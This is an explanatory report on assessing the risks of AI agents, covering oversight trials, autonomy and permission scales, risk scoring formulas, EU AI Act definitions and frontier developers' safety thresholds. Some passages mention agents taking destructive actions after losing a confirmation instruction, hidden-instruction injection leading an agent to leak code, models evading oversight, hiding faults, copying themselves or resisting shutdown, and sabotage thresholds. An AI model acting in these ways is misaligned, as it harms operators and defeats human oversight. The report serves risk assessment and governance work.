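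The reviewers might also catch a smaller share of the errors, even when they are alert, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. A better system may stop making obvious mistakes, such as refunding the wrong customer, while still misreading a complicated contract. The remaining errors might also be more expensive, in which case the company's losses would rise by more than 40 per cent.

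## How to assess the risk of a partly autonomous system

A risk assessment should cover the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its permissions and the people who supervise it. In the refund example, testing only the software would have missed the effect of its reviewers.

### The model is only one part

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists what surrounds the model in a typical agent. Instructions define the agent's role, memory stores information for later use, and tools let it act on other systems. Access controls, automatic checks and approval rules limit the agent's actions, and logs record them. A company can change the risk by changing any of these, without changing the model.

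An agent's risk depends especially on its tools. It might run code only in a sandbox (an isolated environment), or update a company's databases or use outside services. IMDA points out that agents that operate an ordinary computer and browser can do whatever a person could do with the same equipment, so a list of their specially built tools would leave out most of what they can affect.

Testing the model alone also gives inconsistent results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. The benchmarks cover different dangers, such as carrying out a harmful request and obeying instructions hidden in a document, so a model may do well on one and badly on another.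 Four benchmarks are too few to rule out modest agreement, but the result is a reason not to choose a model by a single safety score.

A single autonomy score can also be a poor guide to risk. In its study of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic had Claude rate autonomy and risk separately, from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. An assessor who had only the autonomy scores would inspect the reminders first. The ratings are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

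### Eight factors to record separately

An assessor can avoid this mistake by recording eight factors and keeping them apart.

| Factor | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the system do when it tries? | Tests on tasks like those it will get |
| Goal-directedness | How persistently does it pursue an outcome, and can people redirect it? | Tests that change the goal or order a stop halfway |
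| Affordances | What can it reach and change? | A list of its tools, accounts and connections |
| Permitted autonomy | Which steps may it take without approval? | Written rules and software settings |
| Exercised autonomy | Which steps does it take without approval? | Logs of actual use |
| Reversibility | Which actions can people undo, how quickly and at what cost? | Rehearsed recoveries |
| Quality of oversight | What share of harmful actions do supervisors stop in time? | Trials with planted errors |
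| Severity | What is the worst harm that could plausibly happen? | Past accidents and expert analysis |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on agents that work across organisations, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action space", or what it can reach, as Feng and colleagues do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorises it. A manager's approval doesn't make an email any easier to recall. An action's reversibility also depends on how hard it is to undo in practice. A hospital may have a backup of its patient records, but if restoring them takes three days, deleting them is close to irreversible for patients who need treatment that week. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions.

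Comparing the autonomy a system is permitted with the autonomy it exercises can reveal two problems. If an agent is allowed to install small repairs alone but always asks first, its operator can withdraw the unused permission without affecting its work. If the logs show steps that nobody permitted, the operator needs to find out why before the agent does any more work.

Oversight is the hardest factor to judge from documents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether supervisors detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, how much mental effort oversight takes, and whether the system recovers. An approval button is not evidence of any of these, because someone who has to approve hundreds of actions may miss the one that matters. If an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, its supervisor learns of the action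 but has no control over it.

A company could plant 20 dangerous actions among 1,000 harmless ones and count how many its supervisors stop. If they stop 14, the best estimate of their success rate is 70 per cent, but with so few dangerous actions in the trial, the true rate could easily be from about 50 to 85 per cent. The supervisors may also be more alert than usual if they know about the trial.

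### Setting permission below ability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) describes a method for deciding how much autonomy to permit an agent. The method uses one scale for technical ability and another for permitted autonomy. The paper compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need approval for it.

| Level | Technical ability (C) | Permitted autonomy (A) |
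|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Does one limited task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task people have defined | Carries out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Turns an open-ended goal into a plan and coordinates many tools | Pursues goals within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
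| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | Makes decisions within policies that people authorised beforehand |

At A3, every action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to stored source code as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. At A4 an agent may take irreversible actions, so safety depends on how well people set its goals and limits in advance.

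The procedure runs as follows:

1. Rate the technical ability of the complete system.
2. Treat the permission level with the same number as the upper limit. A system at C4 can have at most A4.
3. Ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible harm, how reversible the actions are, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist.
4. If it is not, lower the permission by one level and ask again.
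5. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, redesign the system instead of deploying it.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to an agent that finds and repairs gaps in data, including readings from drilling sensors. A supervising agent divides the work among four specialist agents. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it has one specialist locate the missing data, a second read the logs to find the cause, and a third start a job that fills the gap. Each specialist is at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because it turns a general goal into a chain of tasks.

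The company could have permitted A4 but chose A3 because an unsupervised repair job might corrupt data that depends on the repaired records, or waste a lot of computing power. A person monitors the results, approves consequential repairs and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 acceptable because staff can check the results against independent records, each specialist usually reasons for only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. But reversibility only helps if someone notices the mistake, and they also warn that a bad repair can silently lower the quality of the data.

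The other example is a system that helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is at C3, but the company limits it to A2, so it only gives advice. Engineers can't check its conclusions against independent records, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well.

The method's main strength is that a company can raise or lower an agent's permission without reassessing its ability. Its weakness is that the assessment depends mostly on step 3, which Zheng and colleagues leave to a company's existing risk questionnaire. Their evidence comes from two systems at their own company. They do not report whether the method reduced harm, and they have not yet studied whether different assessors would choose the same levels.

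The upper limit in step 2 also works better for agents than for simple automation. A reactor's automatic shutdown system needs little reasoning, so it would be at C1. The limit would then allow it at most A1, where a person must request each task, even though the system is designed to act before anyone can.

Operators can also relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends. This works well for common mistakes, but evidence about rare ones takes much longer to collect. An agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake on each task has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks without one. An operator would need about 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, and the later tasks would have to resemble the earlier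 ones.

### Three scoring methods

A large company may have hundreds of agents, and scores can help it decide which to examine first. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

T = min(0.5n₁ + 1n₂ + 2.5n₃ + 5n₄, 20)

- R is the risk score, which can be at most 38.
- I is impact, the greatest harm that a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10.
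- A is autonomy, from 1 to 5. At 1 a person approves every action, at 2 actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes, at 3 a person reviews the logs daily, at 4 only exceptions reach a person, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions.
- T is tool complexity, which the formula caps at 20.
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tools that only read internal and external data.
- n₃ and n₄ are the numbers of tools that make reversible and irreversible changes.

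An agent is in the top risk tier if it scores 28.5 or more, the middle tier if it scores from 15.2 up to 28.5, and the bottom tier if it scores lower. For example, an agent that executes trades, with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, scores 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2, which puts it in the top tier.

The cap stops harmless tools from dominating the score. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. Simply adding the weighted tools to I × A would give 32, close to the trading agent's score, but the formula gives 9.2. However, the cap also hides a serious difference, because four tools that make irreversible transactions get the same tool score as the 60 read-only tools, 20.

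Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their wider framework on 17 simulated agents. They made one agent fail and confirmed that the software blocked every agent that depended on it. This shows that the blocking rule works as designed, but not that agents with higher scores cause more harm.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, the sensitivity of its data and how many people a failure could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, as does level 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, so low ratings on other dimensions cannot offset one serious danger. A typical system that advises doctors or bankers averages only 1.42, but it still reaches the top tier because it handles regulated data.

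The framework also calculates an average, but the average never changes the tier. An agent reaches the middle tier if any dimension is rated 2, and it can't average 1.5 or more without a rating of 2 or 3. The bottom tier requires a 1 on every dimension, so few useful systems will qualify. In the framework's own illustrations, four of seven types of agent are in the top tier and none is in the bottom one. Even a coding tool that only suggests the next line is in the middle tier, although it should be in the bottom one according to another part of the framework.

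The TrustX ratings are illustrations, not measurements, and the framework acknowledges that users may interpret its dimensions differently. One illustration gives agents that make purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, which the framework defines as "read-only or advisory". A user could instead give them a 3, defined as full authority to execute transactions, which fits these agents better and would move them from the middle tier to the top.

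Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, address a different decision, who should have access to a system. Almost anyone could use a system in the bottom tier, while only vetted organisations could use one in the top tier, and their use would be recorded. A system is assessed on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a company can't lower the tier by declaring that a powerful agent is for education.

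Toh and Jain's autonomy scale runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers systems that work for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions, and level 4 covers those that can acquire resources, create other agents or change their own deployment. Either level pushes a system towards the top risk tier, even if its capability alone would put it in the middle tier, because Toh and Jain think autonomy multiplies the consequences of a mistake or misuse. They do not test the model on real systems, and they describe it as a governance framework that depends on a science of evaluation that is still young.

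### Why multiplying ranks misleads

An agent with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 5 has the same I × A, 10, as an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1. The first might rewrite headings on an internal web page without anyone checking them, while the second might prepare very large bank transfers for a clerk to approve. I × A contributes 6 points to each agent's score and the tool score can add at most 8, so neither can score more than 14 and both belong in the bottom tier.

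Multiplication makes sense for amounts, such as probabilities and losses in euros. Suppose the web-page agent has a one-in-ten chance each year of making a mistake that costs €1,000, and the bank agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of making one that costs €10 million. Their expected yearly losses are €100 and €10,000. But impact and autonomy scores are ranks, like the autonomy levels discussed earlier, so an impact of 10 is not five times an impact of 2.

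The result also depends on how the designers number the levels. If autonomy ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, I × A would be 8 for the web-page agent and 0 for the bank agent. The web-page agent would then look riskier, although neither agent had changed.

Ties are not the only problem. Suppose the bank now sends each transfer automatically unless the clerk objects in time. Autonomy rises to 2, and the agent has one irreversible tool, so its score is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14. The agent is still in the bottom tier, even though it could lose the bank €10 million while the clerk is away.

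The impact scale also overlaps with autonomy. Narayanan and Nagaraj's example of an impact score of 10 is an agent that can write directly to a trading system *without human confirmation*. An assessor who followed this example might give an agent a lower impact score because a person checks its work, and then count the same check again when scoring autonomy.

Using the highest rating, as TrustX and Toh and Jain do, prevents low autonomy from cancelling out severe harm. But it would probably put both agents in the top tier, the web-page agent for its autonomy and the bank agent for the harm it could do, so the bank couldn't use the rating to decide which to examine first. Multiplication has the same problem because it makes both look safe. The eight separate entries would let the bank decide. Where the bank has data, it can also estimate probabilities and losses in ordinary units, and it can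 set an absolute limit for harms that no saving would justify.

### One coding agent assessed twice

Suppose an online shop wants a coding agent to diagnose faults in its website. One version of the agent can read the shop's code, logs and test results, and proposes repairs for an engineer to install. A second version can also change the live website and its customer database. Both versions use the same model and the same approval rule.

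| Factor | Read-only access | Access to the live system | Does the entry change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finds the cause of 70% of faults in tests | Same | No |
| Goal-directedness | Stops when told to in all test runs | Same, if the tests included live-system tools | No, but may need a new test |
| Affordances | Reads code, logs and test results | Can also change code and the database | Yes |
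| Permitted autonomy | Needs no approval for each step, but must ask if a test fails | Same rule, which now also covers repairs | Not in wording |
| Exercised autonomy | About 30 steps between human inputs | Unknown until a trial | Yes |
| Reversibility | Makes no changes, but nobody can recall leaked code | Staff can restore code in minutes, but not orders placed since the last backup | Yes |
| Quality of oversight | An engineer reads every repair before installing it | Automatic tests run first, and an engineer sees the log afterwards | Yes |
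| Severity | An engineer installs a bad repair, or code leaks | The shop closes for days and loses customers' orders | Yes |

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent produces 100 repairs a month and one in 200 would damage the shop, which is one harmful repair every two months. In the read-only version, the engineer catches 90 per cent of these, so one gets through about every 20 months. She is watching when it takes effect, which keeps the average cost to €4,000. With live access, automatic tests catch only half of the harmful repairs, so one gets through every four months. It may take effect at night, and the average cost is €20,000. The expected loss is therefore €200 a month in the read-only version and €5,000 a month with live access, which is 25 times as much even though the model's error rate is the same.

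The shop could also combine these two versions. If changes to the database cause 80 per cent of the expected loss in the second version, it could require the engineer's approval for those changes only. If she again catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones, and the cost of each remains the same, that part of the loss falls from €4,000 to €800 a month, and the total from €5,000 to €1,800. The agent can still repair the website's code on its own.

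Live access raises the agent's rating under all the published methods, but for different reasons. Zheng and colleagues' permission level rises from A2 to A4 because their scale depends on whether an agent acts or only advises. Narayanan and Nagaraj's score rises from 12.6 to 22.8, given impact ratings of 5 and 8 and an autonomy rating of 4, which moves the agent from the bottom tier to the middle one. TrustX moves it from the middle tier to the top, provided the logs in the first version contain no regulated data. On Toh and Jain's scale, the autonomy rating rises from about 2 to 3 because the scale includes authority over outside actions. If a report gave only the new tier, the shop would not learn that requiring approval for database changes would remove most of the added loss.

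### What permission levels miss

A permission level describes what an agent may do, and the incidents of July 2026 described earlier showed that agents can do more. The affordances entry should therefore list everything an agent could reach if it ignored its instructions. An assessor also needs to know how the operator enforces each limit. For example, the shop's agent might misunderstand an instruction not to make payments and make one anyway, but it can't do that if it has no password for the payment system.

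Li and colleagues describe how such a sentence can disappear without any attack. An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so its software may summarise the earlier part of a long task. The summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent may then carry on as if nobody had given it. Li and colleagues report real cases in which agents took destructive actions after this happened. A short test would not reveal the problem, because the software would not need to summarise anything.

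Zheng and colleagues' data-repair system constrains its agents with technical controls as well as instructions. It passes the user's identity to each tool, uses software to limit how many times an agent can repeat a process, and keeps a record of its actions that nobody can alter. These controls make it harder for an agent at A3 to act as if it were at A4.

Interactions between agents are harder to assess. TrustX gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, but a group can do things that none of its members can. In the ExxonMobil example, every specialist was at C3 and the complete system was at C4, so taking the highest rating among the specialists would have understated the system's ability. Combining agents' access can also create risks that no single agent poses. If one agent can read confidential files but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read the files,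 they can still leak a file if the first passes what it reads to the second.

Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. Narayanan and Nagaraj map which agents use one another's output. When an agent fails a test, their system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation, the failure of one trading agent blocked six others, including a low-risk program that formatted reports. But the map contains only declared connections, so it might miss agents that exchange messages through a shared folder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* proposes that whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents should oversee the whole chain.

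An assessment also goes out of date when someone adds a tool. Suppose a colleague gives the shop's read-only agent an email account to send its reports. The agent still can't change the website, so its permission level may stay the same, but it can now send confidential code to strangers. An outsider could try to cause this by hiding an instruction in text that the agent reads. TrustX describes a related attack from March 2025, in which invisible characters in configuration files manipulated the output of the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor.

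TrustX tells users to repeat the assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change, so somebody has to notice the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj would automate part of this. Their system scans agents' configuration files for new tools, compares each agent's instructions with the approved version, and suspends the agent if they differ. When the supplier releases a new version of the underlying model, the system also suspends the agent until it passes its tests again. A routine update could therefore halt a bank's agents, and the bank would need staff who could do the agents' work in the meantime.

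## How laws and company safety policies treat autonomy

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may continue learning after release but doesn't have to. A company that sells or uses software in the EU must determine whether the software meets this definition before it can work out its duties under the Act.

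### The entailment claim in EU guidance

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (29 July 2025) explain in paragraphs 14 to 21 what autonomy means in the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. They start from a recital, an introductory passage of the Act, which describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. Systems range from those that people operate entirely by hand to those that run with no human involvement, and only the entirely manual ones fail to meet the autonomy requirement.

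The Commission also says that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", and that a system's capacity to infer is "key to bring about its autonomy". A system that needs a person to supply every input still has some independence if it generates an output that nobody controlled by hand or exactly specified. Suppose a nurse types in a patient's age, temperature and pulse, and a program recommends that a doctor see the patient within the hour. Nobody chose that recommendation, so the program has some independence even though it can only advise.

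This is the entailment claim in its weakest sense, with "intelligence" replaced by inference and "autonomy" by operational independence. The reasoning resembles the argument from delegation, because in both cases the system settles something that people left open. The Commission also calls autonomy a necessary condition for being an AI system, so Step 1 is true by legal definition of every AI system under the Act.

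The Act's requirement of autonomy is binding, but the explanation that inference brings about autonomy appears only in the guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The test excludes very little, and on a literal reading even a pocket calculator passes it. The calculator falls outside the Act because it follows fixed rules and does not infer anything. In one paragraph the Commission refers to a "reasonable" degree of independence, which might be a stricter test, but it does not define the term.

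### The systems the Commission leaves out

The Commission accepts that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition, because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. This is consistent with the weak claim, since these systems still have some of that capacity. But it means that the legal threshold is above zero, and the Commission indicates where it lies by describing four groups of excluded systems.

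| Group | One of the Commission's examples | Reason for the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Improving or approximating established optimisation methods | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating clouds and turbulence | It does no more than basic data processing |
| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's customers | It follows fixed instructions and does not learn, reason or model |
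| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a formula | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule can match its performance |

The first group is the hardest to apply, because the Commission gives linear and logistic regression as examples of established methods. Logistic regression, a common way to build spam filters, adds up weighted pieces of evidence and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a filter learns its weights from labelled emails, without anyone choosing them. It starts at −1, adds 2 if a message contains the word "prize" and subtracts 1.5 if it contains the recipient's first name. A message with only "prize" totals 1, which converts to a 73 per cent chance of spam. A message with both totals −0.5, or 38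 per cent.

Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission gives a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of an AI system. The two passages are consistent if the exclusion covers regression only when it is used to speed up or approximate an optimisation. Whether a program counts as an AI system would then depend on what its method is used for, so two programs that do the same arithmetic could be classified differently.

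As the 32-move example showed, a chess engine makes choices that its user and programmers left open, whether or not it learned to play from data. Independence therefore can't explain why, in its chess example, the Commission excludes only the program with a hand-written formula. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable a system to infer, and this program works by searching ahead. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching ahead, would probably not be an AI system on the Commission's description.

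Some systems excluded from the EU's AI Act are more independent than systems it covers. One of the European Commission's examples is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth as demand changes. Nobody has time to approve each allocation, whereas a person reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it. The Commission excludes the satellite system partly because it performs about as well as established methods.

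These exclusions don't seem to follow a single principle. Some depend on a system's technique and others on its purpose or performance. The Commission also suggests that many years of established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Age is the weakest of these criteria, because a method doesn't become less autonomous as it gets older. A regulator who relied on age would eventually have to exclude neural networks.

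The exclusions can be defended on practical grounds, since they keep spreadsheets and ordinary statistics out of a law on AI. A boundary that serves this purpose need not mark any deep difference between machines. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list is possible. But the uncertainty matters for uses such as credit scoring. The Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and banks have long used logistic regression for it. The bank and its supplier have extensive duties if such a model is an AI system and none under the Act if it is not, although a customer whom the model wrongly rejects is refused the loan in both cases.

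### Use determines the risk category

The EU AI Act bans certain practices, regulates high-risk systems and requires transparency from a few other kinds of system. Having some autonomy is not enough to bring a system under these rules, and the European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

A system is high-risk under Article 6 if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety check. It can also be high-risk if it is used in a listed area such as hiring, education, credit or critical infrastructure. A program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk even if it only advises a recruiter, while a coding agent building a hobbyist's game normally is not, even if it works all night and rarely asks for approval. The Act therefore includes a version of step 1 but does not use step 2 to decide who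 has duties.

Autonomy can still matter indirectly under the EU AI Act. Article 6 exempts a system in a listed high-risk area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. A program that only sorts scanned job applications by date might qualify, provided it does not profile the applicants. The exemption depends on how much a system influences decisions, so it would not normally cover a program whose recommendations people accept almost every time, even if a person signs every decision.

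Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to its risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The Commission also calls autonomy an important consideration for providers designing that oversight. It says that limited human intervention in a high-risk area "may, under certain conditions" create additional risks, which is a much weaker claim than that any autonomy involves some risk.

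The definition and the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duty to match oversight to a system's autonomy is therefore not yet in effect.

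### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Running 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

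Autonomy is one of those criteria. The summary in the European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions training data, numbers of users, scalability and the tools a model can access. In a separate answer about AI agents, the Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model trained with less computation than the threshold could therefore fall under the strictest rules partly because it can work independently. This is the closest the Act comes to step 2, although the decision rests on an overall assessment.

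Annex XIII treats a model's autonomy and access to tools as part of evaluating its capabilities. But how much autonomy a model is allowed depends on the companies that build products with it, and they may not have built them yet when the Commission evaluates the model.

Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists the ability to operate autonomously as one possible source of systemic risk. It lists a model's tendencies, such as misalignment, and its affordances, such as access to tools, as separate sources.

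### The OECD and ISO definitions

The EU took most of its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but changed the role of autonomy. The OECD's 2023 definition describes a system that infers how to generate outputs, then adds that AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness. This wording allows for AI systems with no autonomy, whereas the European Commission interprets the EU definition as excluding them.

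The OECD's explanatory memorandum defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated work to it. The EU uses the word in roughly the same way, to mean operational independence.

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology published in 2022, defines a system as autonomous only if it can change its goals or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that runs without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". The standard's scale runs from 0 to 6, with full automation at 5 and autonomy at 6.

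By this standard, a driverless taxi that carries passengers all day without help is automated. It would become autonomous if it could decide for itself to deliver parcels instead, or to work in a city nobody had approved. The ISO definition is slightly wider than the ability to set one's own goals, because a system could move to a new domain while pursuing its original goal. Step 1 is false under this definition, since a spam filter cannot change its goal or its domain.

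The Commission cites this ISO standard for the meaning of "inference" but not "autonomy". A supplier could truthfully tell an EU regulator that its spam filter has some autonomy and tell a customer who uses ISO terms that it has none.

### Autonomy in company safety policies

Several developers of the most capable AI models have published policies that identify dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards those capabilities require. The capability level that requires stronger safeguards is usually called a threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all began with a category or threshold for autonomy and later replaced it.

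| Company | Early treatment of autonomy | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Model autonomy" is one of four tracked categories (2023) | A research category, and part of the most severe cybersecurity threshold (2025–2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Autonomy has its own threshold (2024) | Thresholds for evading oversight and for AI research (2025) |
| Anthropic | Basic autonomous abilities are enough to reach AI Safety Level 3 (2023) | One element of a threshold for sabotage, with a separate threshold for AI research (2026) |

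The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* graded models from low to critical on cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and autonomy. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that "long-range autonomy" became a research category, which is for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the research categories also cover whether a model can hide its abilities, copy itself or prevent shutdown.

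Autonomy still matters within the tracked categories. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's Critical cybersecurity threshold because, with suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The last condition matters because the need for human guidance limits the number of attacks. If a criminal group employs 20 experts who can each guide one attack a week, it can carry out 20 a week. If the model needs no guidance, the limit depends mainly on how much computing power the group can afford.

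OpenAI has also made safeguards depend on what a model can access, whatever threshold the model has reached. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it changed how it contains models during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it moves to public use, the company checks whether the combined protections are sufficient for both the model's capabilities and its access.

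OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats loss of control as a separate risk. The definition covers models that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, refers to the same four crimes. Under the second part of OpenAI's definition, autonomy depends on what the model does, so a model that stole money without approval would qualify whether it was pursuing its own goal or its user's.

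OpenAI may change its thresholds again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its framework. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks.

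Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. The score does not change when a company gives the model tools or lets it act without approval. Developers could use a perplexity threshold to decide when to improve their monitoring, but it would not distinguish a chatbot from a coding agent built on the same model.

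### Google DeepMind's change of threshold

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a threshold for autonomy. A model would reach it if it could acquire money and other resources on its own and use them to keep additional copies of itself running on rented hardware. Reaching this threshold required much more than the ability to work without approval.

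In February 2025 the company replaced this threshold with two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. For such models, the company proposes using software to monitor their written reasoning. Version 3 of the policy, from September 2025, kept these levels and the separate thresholds for AI research.

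The change shifted attention from models surviving without people to models evading them. A model could evade people even if it had little permission to act on its own. For example, a coding assistant that needs approval for every change could hide a fault in code that its supervisor then approves.

### Anthropic's combined threshold

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. A model could reach level 3 by showing basic autonomous abilities, even if it did not make misuse much more dangerous. According to Anthropic (2026), its autonomy tests at the time were meant to represent tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It later focused on models' ability to do AI research, and in March 2025 set one threshold for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

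One of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these properties must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely.

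This threshold comes closer than the others to Bengio and colleagues' account of agency, because it combines access, goal-directedness and ability. A highly independent system that controls nothing important would not meet it, and neither would a system with extensive access that could not plan or deceive. Anthropic thinks the threshold is most likely to apply first inside AI companies, where a system might influence how its successors are trained or alter the evidence about their safety.

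Models meet the fourth threshold, on automated research, if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also meet it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without them, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

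Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

The first route requires models that can do the work of the whole research staff. The second measures AI's effect on research and does not require much operational independence. A company could keep permitted autonomy low, with researchers approving every line of code and every experiment, and still cross the threshold if AI helped them progress twice as fast.

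Anthropic announced in a 10 November 2026 amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold by the second route (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the announcement concerned the company's expected progress.

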